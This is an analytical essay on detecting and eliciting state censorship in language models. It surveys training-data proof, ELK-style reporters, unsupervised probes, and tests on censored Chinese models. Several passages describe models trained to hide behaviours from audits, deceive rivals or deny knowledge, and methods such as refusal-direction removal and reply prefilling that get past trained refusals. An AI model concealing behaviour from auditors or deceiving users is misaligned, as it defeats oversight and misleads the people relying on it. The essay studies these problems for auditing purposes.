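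A developer might also try to hide a behaviour from this kind of test. The researchers simulated this by training a model to quote Voldemort when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter, with a penalty that kept its activations close to the reference. The penalty weakened the signal, but the hidden behaviour also appeared in fewer than half of the cases where it should have. The researchers tried this with only one behaviour, and all the models in the study had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

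### Ox Alpha, a model with a known developer

In August 2026 a developer anonymously released a model called Ox Alpha. Tokenizer tests pointed to Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, and Z.ai confirmed on 26 August that the model was its own. The tests alone could not have proved who made the model, because another company could have built on one of Z.ai's open models and kept its tokenizer.

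CTGT, a company that sells tools for controlling the behaviour of AI models, also tested Ox Alpha and reported strong censorship on seven topics and almost none on the others. CTGT has a commercial interest in finding such problems, and the result depends on which topics it chose to test.

If the result is right, such a sharp boundary is better evidence of a developer's policy than of a censored corpus. Chinese censors have removed text on far more than seven subjects. Missing text should also leave gradual gaps in a model's knowledge, small for famous events, larger for minor ones and complete for the most obscure. Strong censorship of a few subjects looks more like the result of targeted post-training, as Qwen3-8B's censorship of Tiananmen did.

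Knowing the developer would not have been enough to predict this policy, because Zhipu's earlier models GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 differed greatly in how closely they followed the official line. China's rules do make it more likely that a Chinese developer has filtered some of its training data.

The case reveals much less about the corpus. The model must recognise the seven topics to treat them differently, so its training data probably mentioned them, but the mentions could have come from a single official account or from thousands of independent ones. Normal answers on the remaining topics suggest that enough text about them survived any filtering, but a handful of well-known topics can't show whether obscure ones are missing. Z.ai's confirmation established who made Ox Alpha but not what it was trained on, so auditors can use it to check inferences about the model's origin but not about its training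 data.

### Evidence from outside the model

The most direct way to learn what a corpus contains is to search it. When a developer publishes its training data, as OLMo 2's developer did, anyone can search for an event and count the accounts on each side. An auditor can then show that an account is absent as well as present, although a search may not find texts that describe the event in unexpected words. Few developers of leading models publish their training data, partly because of copyright disputes and competition.

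The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, asks about the main sources of data, including the web domains that supplied the most text. Such a summary could show that a developer relied heavily on state news sites or used no foreign ones. But if other corpora resemble CulturaX, where most state-coordinated text was on other kinds of website, the summary would miss most of that text. It also wouldn't show which pages the developer removed from the listed domains.

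A summary can be wrong, so an auditor might want proof that the developer really used the data it describes. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to provide this, called proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier the training data, the code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The verifier repeats parts of the training, starting from a saved copy each time, and checks that the result closely matches the next copy. The verifier can also check that each copy is unusually good at predicting the data it has supposedly just seen, because models temporarily memorise recent text. Both checks take far less computation than repeating the whole training run.

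This would require far more cooperation than any of the tests on a finished model. The developer would have to keep records during training and show its data to someone, although that could be a trusted inspector rather than the public. A developer that removed texts on a government's orders may not be free to agree.

Even a perfect proof would show only what the developer trained on. If a platform deleted posts about a protest before the developer's crawler reached them, the developer could truthfully prove that it had filtered nothing. The auditor would need a record from outside the corpus, such as the archive of censored Chinese articles that Qiu and colleagues used. The auditor could then check those articles against a verified corpus to see which were missing from the training data. Such records exist only where somebody saved a copy before the censor acted.

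## Eliciting what a censored model knows

If a developer has trained a model not to state a fact, the fact may still be in its weights. One way to recover it is to train a system that reports what the model knows. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used a non-political example to explain why such training can go wrong.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

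In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering internally, but people who see only the video can't detect it.

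Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developer trains the reporter on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hopes it will also answer correctly when people can't tell what happened.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms, so it would report the theft. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe, which is that the diamond is safe. The two give the same answers whenever people can see what happened, and nothing in the training data favours the translator.

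Errors in the labels make the problem worse. If people consistently mislabel some situations, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and gets a lower training loss than the translator, which gives the true answer. Christiano and colleagues write that avoiding this requires, in some sense, "zero systematic error". They mostly set the issue aside because they thought bad labels would be easier to fix than the original problem, that both reporters fit correct labels equally well.

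### Training a reporter on censored labels

Censorship produces this kind of systematic error. Suppose a developer trains a reporter on 10,000 questions labelled from official sources, and 500 of the labels are false. A direct translator would fail to match those 500 labels. A reporter that predicts the official answer (a "censor simulator") would match all 10,000, so training would favour it. A mixed reporter that translates faithfully on most subjects but repeats the official account on the censored ones would do just as well. Either reporter's answers on the censored subjects would give the official account rather than what the model knows.

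If the developer left out the 500 questions, the translator and the censor simulator would be tied. That would be an improvement, but the developer would then get whichever one the training procedure finds more easily.

A chatbot resembles such a reporter because post-training rewards answers that raters accept. Where the law requires official answers on some subjects, post-training rewards the model for simulating the censor on those subjects. This extends Christiano and colleagues' argument and is not an experimental result.

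Most of the remedies they suggest for bad labels work less well under censorship:

- The developer could penalise only those answers that people are confident are wrong. But raters who rely on official sources may be confident that a true answer is wrong, and raters who know better may not be free to approve it.
- The developer could find and discard the few labels that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. Official labels are numerous and agree with one another, so few of them would stand out.
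- The developer could use a method that needs less data. If 10,000 examples were enough, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable, but the rate in the invented example is 500 times that.

Another of their suggestions looks more useful, which is to train several reporters on different kinds of data and take a warning from any one of them seriously. A developer could train one reporter on labels from people the censor can't reach, then examine the questions where it disagrees with the others. People outside a censored country often know what happened inside it, whereas perhaps nobody can see what really happened in the vault.

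Researchers still use the distinction between the two reporters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. By analogy, a developer could label each training answer by how free its author was to tell the truth. The model might still learn only what the freest of those authors would say.

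### Searching for truth without labels

If the labels can't be trusted, a method that needs none would be attractive. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed the first well-known one, contrast-consistent search. It takes a yes-no question and writes out two versions, one answered "yes" and one answered "no". A probe reads the model's activations for each version and gives the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each is true. Training minimises

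[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give a loss of 0.0025, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. Training doesn't use the right answers, but the researchers used them afterwards to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "true".

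Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right an average of 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. The test with misleading prompts was more relevant to suppression. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall.

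A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the method doesn't single out truth. Suppose a feature h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, and the probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is then zero whatever h represents, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

Their experiments showed that this happens in practice. They added the opinion of a character called Alice to a set of film reviews, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another experiment, they described Alice's general attitude without stating her opinion on each question. Almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the questions related to that attitude.

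A government's position could play the same role as Alice's opinion. An official account that affirms a claim also denies its negation, so a probe that predicts the official answer can reach as low a loss as one that predicts the truth. A probe trained without labels on statements about Chinese politics could therefore learn to simulate the censor.

Later researchers tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, to stop distracting features from dominating. But in early 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a range of methods, including ones trained on easy labelled questions, and found none reliable on harder data (*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*).

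Their results on politics are the most discouraging for work on censorship. One dataset held statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was true, almost every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes. The models had no post-training, so political leaning was more prominent than truth even before any developer had trained them to hide something.

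The methods were also overconfident. Given a mixture of political value judgements and solutions to maths problems, they were about as confident on the value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on the maths. An auditor who used such a method on a disputed event could get a confident verdict that reflects only which side a statement favours.

### Models trained to make errors

Probes have done better when some trusted labels were available. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In one task, the Bob version accepted sums whose first digit was too high by one. The researchers trained probes on the Alice questions and tested them on the Bob questions.

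The measure of success was the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance that a probe recovered. The best method recovered 89 percent, or 75 percent when it was trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. On the hard questions, the average AUC was 0.53 for untruthful performance and 0.87 for truthful performance, so recovering 75 percent of the gap meant an AUC of about 0.79. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 percent when it was trained on the easy Alice questions, but only 15 percent when it was trained on all the questions, as its inventors intended.

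These models were deliberately trained on both the correct answers and the errors, so they had learned the truth. A censored model may not have. The probes also worked partly because the truth and Bob's mistakes differed enough that a probe trained on Alice's answers usually kept tracking the truth.

Using a probe to read what a model knows can fail badly, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated with a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true bit from the answer the task calls for, because the two are always the same. If the probe learns to track the answer, it will get the true bit wrong whenever the model is talking to a rival, since the two are then always opposite.

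One model, which Jayabahu trained with rewards, deceived the rival every time. On those conversations, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006, so it ranked true and false almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. A researcher with only the first result might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples. The prompt stated the bit outright, so recovering a fact from a model's weights could be harder.

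The same ambiguity affects a probe trained on uncontroversial facts about China. Official and independent sources agree that Beijing is the capital, so the probe might be measuring either truth or official approval. To tell which, auditors need to include training questions on which the official account is false, with correct labels from independent sources. They may need only a few of these trusted labels.

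### A test on models that are actually censored

Until recently, most tests of elicitation used models that researchers had trained to hide something. For example, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to act on a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The methods that worked best in every setting relied on prefilling the model's reply. But a secret added through brief extra training may be easier to extract than one a company has trained a commercial model to keep.

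*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models instead. Its 90 test questions cover 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, Falun Gong, Tibet, Liu Xiaobo and the Great Leap Forward. Each question has a list of reference facts, with more than 1,500 facts in all. For example, the facts for the question of why police detained Liu in 2008 include some about Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms that he helped draft.

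They asked each question ten times. A language model then checked whether each answer stated, contradicted or left out each reference fact. A fact counted as recovered if more of the ten answers stated it than contradicted it. The table gives the results for two models from Alibaba, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. The remaining facts never came up, apart from any that were stated and contradicted equally often.

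| Method | Qwen3-32B: recovered | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: recovered | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Instructions to be truthful | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Prefilling the model's reply | 77.4% | 14.7% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Steering activations towards truthfulness | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| Removing the direction linked to refusals | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
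| Truthful answers to other questions in the prompt | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| Finetuning on honesty data | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 97.8% | 0.8% | 97.8% | 0.8% |

Finetuning the smaller model on examples of honesty produced the largest improvement, raising the share of recovered facts from 26.5 to 73.2 percent. The examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so they can't have taught the model the facts. The same finetuning was among the least effective methods for the larger model. Reasoning before answering made little difference for either model.

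The researchers also tried the two best methods that need no access to the weights on three much larger models:

| Model | Recovered with no method | Plain text | Truthful answers in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

An auditor relying on DeepSeek-R1's ordinary answers would have learned about a quarter of the facts, although the model's weights held at least nine tenths of them. No method removed all the falsehoods from any model's answers. With the better of the two methods, 5.6 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 13.8 percent of Qwen3.5's still contradicted at least one reference fact.

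Some of these methods seem to work more by disrupting the censorship than by encouraging honesty. Filling the prompt with ordinary conversations also made Qwen3-32B's answers more accurate, even though the conversations weren't about facts. Finetuning on a general collection of instructions and answers helped too, but the model was less honest when the researchers replaced the original answers with ones written by a DeepSeek model. The source of unrelated post-training data can therefore affect how much a model reveals.

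### Asking a model to judge its own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether a censored model could recognise its own false answers. The table gives each method's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of false answers it flagged and the share of true answers it passed. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Judge | Answers from Qwen3-32B | Answers from Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
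| GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same censored model, shown the answer as if another model had written it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same censored model, asked whether its last answer was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| A probe trained on unrelated statements | 71.3% | 82.7% |

When the answer seemed to be someone else's, Qwen3-32B scored within six points of the uncensored judge. The smaller model was 13 points behind, mainly because it flagged 29 percent of the truthful answers as well as nearly all the false ones. When asked about its own last answer, it called that answer inaccurate more often when it was true than when it was false. Its post-training may have affected how it discusses its own statements more than how it assesses other people's.

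A model that flags its own false answer doesn't believe it in the sense used here. However, a judge might flag a false answer because it sounds like an official statement, without knowing what happened. The probe, too, may be detecting something other than truth in the censored answers, since it barely separates true from false on general questions. Its AUC on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, was only 0.61 for the larger model and 0.53 for the smaller one.

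### Limits of the test

The choice of questions makes this a study of suppressed knowledge. The researchers had a language model write 80 questions about the best-known aspects of each subject. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately and set ten aside for tuning their methods. They scored a refusal as halfway between true and false, so the selection favoured questions that drew falsehoods over ones the model always refused. The models sometimes answered correctly, from which the researchers concluded that the models had the knowledge. Famous subjects like these are the most likely to survive in a censored corpus, so the high recovery rates don't apply to lesser-known events, such as a strike in a small city.

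The reference facts also come from language models. GPT-4.1-mini answered each question 20 times, the researchers kept claims that appeared at least three times, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked them. The comparison score of 97.8 percent is therefore close to a measure of a model's agreement with itself. If both models have learned the same error, a censored model that gets the point right would count as wrong, and the list omits any fact that both lack. Their training data may well be skewed, since Waight and colleagues found signs of Chinese state media in other OpenAI models, and foreign reporting also contains errors.

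Some entries aren't simple facts. One is the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation into a 2019 police operation in a Hong Kong metro station "further entrenched public suspicion". Others are claims the Chinese government itself would affirm, such as that Liu was charged with inciting subversion, so a model could get credit for them without revealing anything it had been trained to hide.

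On these questions the official account is nearly always false or incomplete, so a method that merely pushed a model to contradict the government would score well. Jayabahu's ally-trained probe similarly looked perfect until the truth differed from the expected answer. The plain-text method is the most vulnerable to this problem, because it has the model contrast a censored reply with an unbiased one. Contradicting the official line wouldn't by itself produce the right names and dates, so the method must be recovering some knowledge. But a fairer test would include questions on which the government is right and a popular accusation against it is wrong.

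### Suppression, false belief and absence

The results of elicitation depend on why a model's ordinary answer is wrong. Elicitation can work very well for suppressed facts. Before finetuning, 29.8 percent of the reference facts never came up in Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, and an auditor might have concluded that they were missing from its training data. After finetuning on honesty data, that share fell to 6.6 percent.

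If a model has learned a falsehood in place of the fact, successful elicitation will return the falsehood. Suppose a model had read only the official account of Liu Xiaobo, in which he was a criminal who tried to subvert the state. A direct translator would report that account, because it is what the model has learned. More honesty training wouldn't help, since the model would already be reporting what it believes.

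Probes for deception have the same limit. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared a model that lied with one that had come to believe its falsehoods. The probes detected the liar 96 to 100 percent of the time but missed the believer. Such probes rely on signs that a model represents its own statement as false, and a believer shows none. Similarly, when Slocum and colleagues implanted plausible falsehoods, ordinary truth probes classed them as true.

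Researchers who use censored answers to test these probes therefore need to know whether the model knew its answers were false. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a language model to label answers on censored Chinese subjects as truthful or deceptive. The labelling model sees only the question and the final answer, so it can tell that an answer is false but not that the model that wrote it knew better. If a probe doesn't flag an answer labelled deceptive, the probe may have failed, or the model may have believed what it wrote.

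If a model doesn't know a fact, elicitation can't recover it, though the model may still produce an answer. Removing the direction linked to refusals cut Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals from 17.6 to 0.6 percent of its answers, but the share of answers that contradicted a reference fact rose from 45.4 to 57.8 percent. Some of the new false answers may be official claims that the refusals had hidden, and others may be made up. An auditor who pressed a model until it answered could mistake a made-up answer for knowledge the model had withheld.

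Asking a model the same question repeatedly can help expose invented answers, which tend to vary. Even with the elicitation method that worked best on it, Qwen3-VL-8B contradicted a fifth of the reference facts more often than it stated them. Casademunt and colleagues published their transcripts, so other researchers could check whether the model repeats the same contradictions across answers. A repeated contradiction could be either a falsehood the model learned or suppression that the method failed to remove.

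## Honesty in a model trained on filtered text

Elicitation gets a model to report what it has learned, which helps users only if what it has learned is true. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) distinguishes an honest system, which says what it believes, from a truthful one, which says what is true. A system with false beliefs can therefore be honest without being truthful.

Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant kills 90 people, and the government announces 12 deaths. Censors delete most of what witnesses write, so the training corpus contains 900 passages that give the official figure and ten that give the real one. A model trained on it might put a probability of about 99 percent on 12. If the model gives that number in every language and uses it to work out the region's accident rate, it is being honest when it answers 12, even though the figure is false.

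Training this model to be more honest would mislead more people. Suppose the developer had also taught it to avoid the subject, so that of 100 users who ask about the explosion, 60 get a refusal and 40 get a vague reply that mentions 12 deaths. If the model were then rewarded in training for stating its beliefs plainly, it would give all 100 users the false figure and present it as nearly certain. The honesty finetuning that Casademunt and colleagues tested made answers more accurate because their models had already learned many of the facts.

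Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. They don't count a falsehood as negligent if misleading outside sources caused it, so the model in the example might meet the standard. The developer has a weaker excuse if the developer removed the witnesses' accounts.

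They also warn of "strategic delusion", in which a system holds convenient false beliefs and so can assert them honestly. A government that expects auditors to test chatbots for lying has a reason to prefer models that believe its account over models that conceal a different one.

### A filter designed to survive checking

Gaps are easier to notice when they are random. Suppose 40 documents about the explosion contain indirect clues to the real death toll, such as funeral notices or an order for a memorial with 90 names. If a technical fault deletes 90 percent of all documents at random, about four of them should remain. The chance of losing all 40 is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent, so a careful reasoner would usually find a clue that doesn't fit a toll of 12.

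A censor who wants the false figure to survive checking will look for those clues too. Let q be the chance that none remains. Suppose a reasoner initially thinks the official figure is equally likely to be true or false, then searches the corpus and finds no contradiction. If a true figure never produces a contradiction, and the reasoner notices every remaining clue, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1 / (1 + q) that the official figure is true.

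| Cause of the missing documents | Chance that no clue remains | Probability that the official figure is true, after a search finds no contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Random loss of 90 percent | 1.5% | 99% |
| A censor who finds 95 percent of the clues | 13% | 89% |
| A censor who finds 99 percent of the clues | 67% | 60% |

The search nearly settles the question if text was lost at random, but it is only weak evidence if a thorough censor removed the text. A reasoner who mistakes censorship for random loss would be 99 percent sure when only 60 percent confidence is justified.

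Consistency shows only that all the texts could be true together, and a carefully edited false account can meet that condition. Slocum and colleagues also found that a model learns a falsehood more easily when the documents agree with one another. A government could find the remaining contradictions by questioning a language model about the event, then delete the texts behind any inconvenient answers.

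### What the censor can't easily remove

A government has little power over what people abroad write in other languages. This matters most for famous events, because a model rarely carries facts from one language to another about subjects that the foreign text seldom mentions, such as an explosion at a provincial plant.

Physical and statistical records are hard to falsify because they have to agree with one another and people need them for other purposes. If a government denied a famine, a later census would still show too few people born in those years, and school enrolment would fall about six years afterwards. To hide the famine, officials would have to alter all these records to match, and would then lack the figures they need to plan schools. But such records expose only large events, and 78 unreported deaths would not be noticeable in a national mortality table.

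Text about censorship is a third limit. A government that delegates censorship has to tell companies what to remove, as China does in its published standard on training data, and researchers keep archives of deleted articles. If a model has learned that censors remove reports of industrial accidents, it has a reason to doubt the official toll even when it has seen no other figure. The absence of contrary reports is then poor evidence for that toll, since they would be missing whether 12 people died or 90.

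### Whether models know what they don't know

A model can act on such doubts only if it recognises the limits of its knowledge. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which asks factual questions from many fields and penalises wrong answers. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions the model doesn't get right where it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

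In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent with GPT-6 Astra. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Month reported | Hallucination rate |
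|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |

Models that answer more questions correctly don't necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, but it guessed on well over half of the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses more often than Argon, even though it answers ten percentage points more of the questions correctly. Out of 100 questions, Carbon would answer about 58 correctly and five wrongly, and abstain on 37.

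Scoring rules help explain why models guess. As *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out, abstaining usually earns nothing or less, while a guess always has some chance of being right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and an abstention earns 0. A model that is right with probability p does better by answering if

p > c / (1 + c).

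With no penalty, guessing always pays. If c is 1, it pays above 50 percent confidence, and if c is 9, above 90 percent.

Even the higher penalty would not stop the model in the example from answering, because it is 99 percent sure that 12 people died. The benchmark would count its answer as a hallucination, although the model isn't guessing. Abstention training is more likely to help when deletion has left a model with no account of an event, since its probabilities should then be spread over many possible answers. A model that rarely hallucinates on general questions might therefore still fail to abstain on a subject that a government has flooded with false text.

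The same paper proposes conformal abstention, which builds on a statistical method that uses questions with known answers to set a threshold for abstaining. Such methods control the error rate only if those questions resemble users' questions and the recorded answers are correct. If the answers came from official sources, the threshold would control how often the model disagreed with the government.

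Models also answer questions after noticing a problem in the question. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) tested models on questions that left out essential information. Reinforcement learning made two open models, one from the Qwen family and one from DeepSeek, better at detecting the omission and at abstaining. But even after this training, they detected the omission more often than they abstained, so they sometimes recognised that a question had no definite answer and gave one anyway.

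Training a model to reason at length can make this worse. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested many kinds of unanswerable question and found that such training reduced abstention. The benchmark counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty or challenges the question, even without refusing outright. *PhantomBench* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether results on unanswerable questions also apply to rare but real subjects. A censored local event is one of these subjects, and questions about it do have answers.

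### Whether knowing the source changes the answer

A model might discount state text if it knew where the text came from. In the closest test, Slocum and colleagues put a notice on their synthetic documents warning that they were false, but this weakened belief only in blatant falsehoods. The models could understand the notice, and easily recognised such documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models either don't apply this judgement during training or apply it and absorb the claims anyway.

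Warning the model after training also did little against the plausible claims, but the warning didn't identify which claim was false. Telling a model that a specific claim came from a propaganda office might work better, but someone would have to identify the claim first.

Ordinary training data rarely carries such labels, and a model can learn a claim without learning who made it. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026), by the editor of the policy site Tech Policy Press, quotes a warning from Waight and colleagues that this process "severs information and opinion from their source". A chatbot that retrieves web pages can at least name the outlet, but that doesn't identify the original source if the outlet copied state news without crediting it.

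### What an honest model could say

An honest model could attribute the claim to its source and explain why the claim is uncertain. If asked about the explosion, it could say that the government reported 12 deaths, that censors restrict independent reporting on such accidents, and that it can't confirm the figure. Each of those statements is true even if the model has never seen the figure of 90. The standard in *Truthful AI* allows claims with such caveats.

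The model would have to use the caveat selectively. Most official statistics are not lies, and users would learn to ignore a caveat that the model attached to rainfall figures and death tolls alike. The caveat would be more useful where a government has a motive to mislead and a record of doing so, but the model's knowledge of that record comes from the same filtered text.

A model that gives one account of an event in Chinese and another in English could present both in a single answer without being retrained on new facts. Presenting rival accounts doesn't help when the model has learned only the official account. It can also make a fabricated account seem as credible as a well-documented one, so the answer should include the evidence for each.

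Abstaining keeps a model from making a false statement, but it can also help the censor. If a model declined to discuss every event on which the evidence had been restricted, a government could stop it from discussing a subject by deleting the evidence. If the model mentions the censorship when it abstains, the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

### Who decides what is true

Auditors can test a model's honesty without an authority on the facts, because they compare what the model says with what it believes. But a model that sincerely states false beliefs passes that test. A test of truthfulness would catch the false statements without anyone having to work out what the model believes, but somebody has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues themselves warn that political interests could capture the bodies that decide this and use them for censorship and propaganda.

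A state can easily adopt the language of truthfulness. China's Interim Measures call for truthful and accurate training data, and they also require providers to uphold socialist values. A developer could remove the witnesses' accounts of the explosion and describe the change as an improvement in accuracy.

One reply is to let users choose between competing evaluators. A participant in a discussion of *Truthful AI* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, suggested this and said that standards could be voluntary. Another worried that it would produce several regimes of censorship and propaganda, which would be better than one but worse than none. They suggested regulating AI systems designed to persuade people instead. Competition helps only where people can choose a foreign or independent evaluator, and a government that licenses chatbots can remove that choice.

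Evaluators could also publish their standards, so that outsiders can check whether they treat similar claims alike. But publishing a standard doesn't make it neutral. China's standard for training data is public and includes political requirements.

Publishing the evidence for each decision is a stronger safeguard. An evaluator who ruled that 12 people died would have to publish hospital and burial records, and critics could look for gaps in them. A government could forge those records, but that takes more work than announcing a verdict and creates more chances for a mistake. Critics could also challenge one decision without rejecting the evaluator altogether.

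### Whether state censorship is different in kind

Some of this argument applies to every model, since every corpus is curated. The blocklist used for C4 removed a large share of the text in African American English, with no government involved. Publishers withhold articles, developers choose which sites to collect, and writers in free countries share mistaken assumptions. On this view, state censorship differs from ordinary curation only in degree. A wrong answer misleads a user just as much whether a censor or a careless filter caused it.

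The opposing view is that coordination and concealment make state censorship different in kind. Coordination changes how strongly agreement between sources supports a claim. Suppose five newspapers report the same death toll, and each is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. If they investigated independently, a reader who started at even odds should now put the odds that the toll is true at 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If all five printed one government script, the odds are only 4 to 1. A model that learns from the five articles as if they were independent will be far too confident, and removing exact duplicates won't fix this if each newspaper reworded the script.

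Concealment makes it harder to correct for that coordination. C4's blocklist was public, so Dodge and colleagues could rebuild the corpus without the blocklist and measure what it had removed. A NewsGuard editor quoted by Hendrix says that state-backed outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media. When a model repeats these outlets' claims without citing a source, it makes their origin even harder to see.

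Commercial developers also apply one set of filters to a whole corpus and usually keep the details secret. State censorship differs more clearly in its effect on corrections. When an uncensored newspaper gets a death toll wrong, a rival can publish the right one, and later corpora will contain both. A censor removes the correction too, so a model trained years later may still honestly report the wrong figure of 12 deaths.
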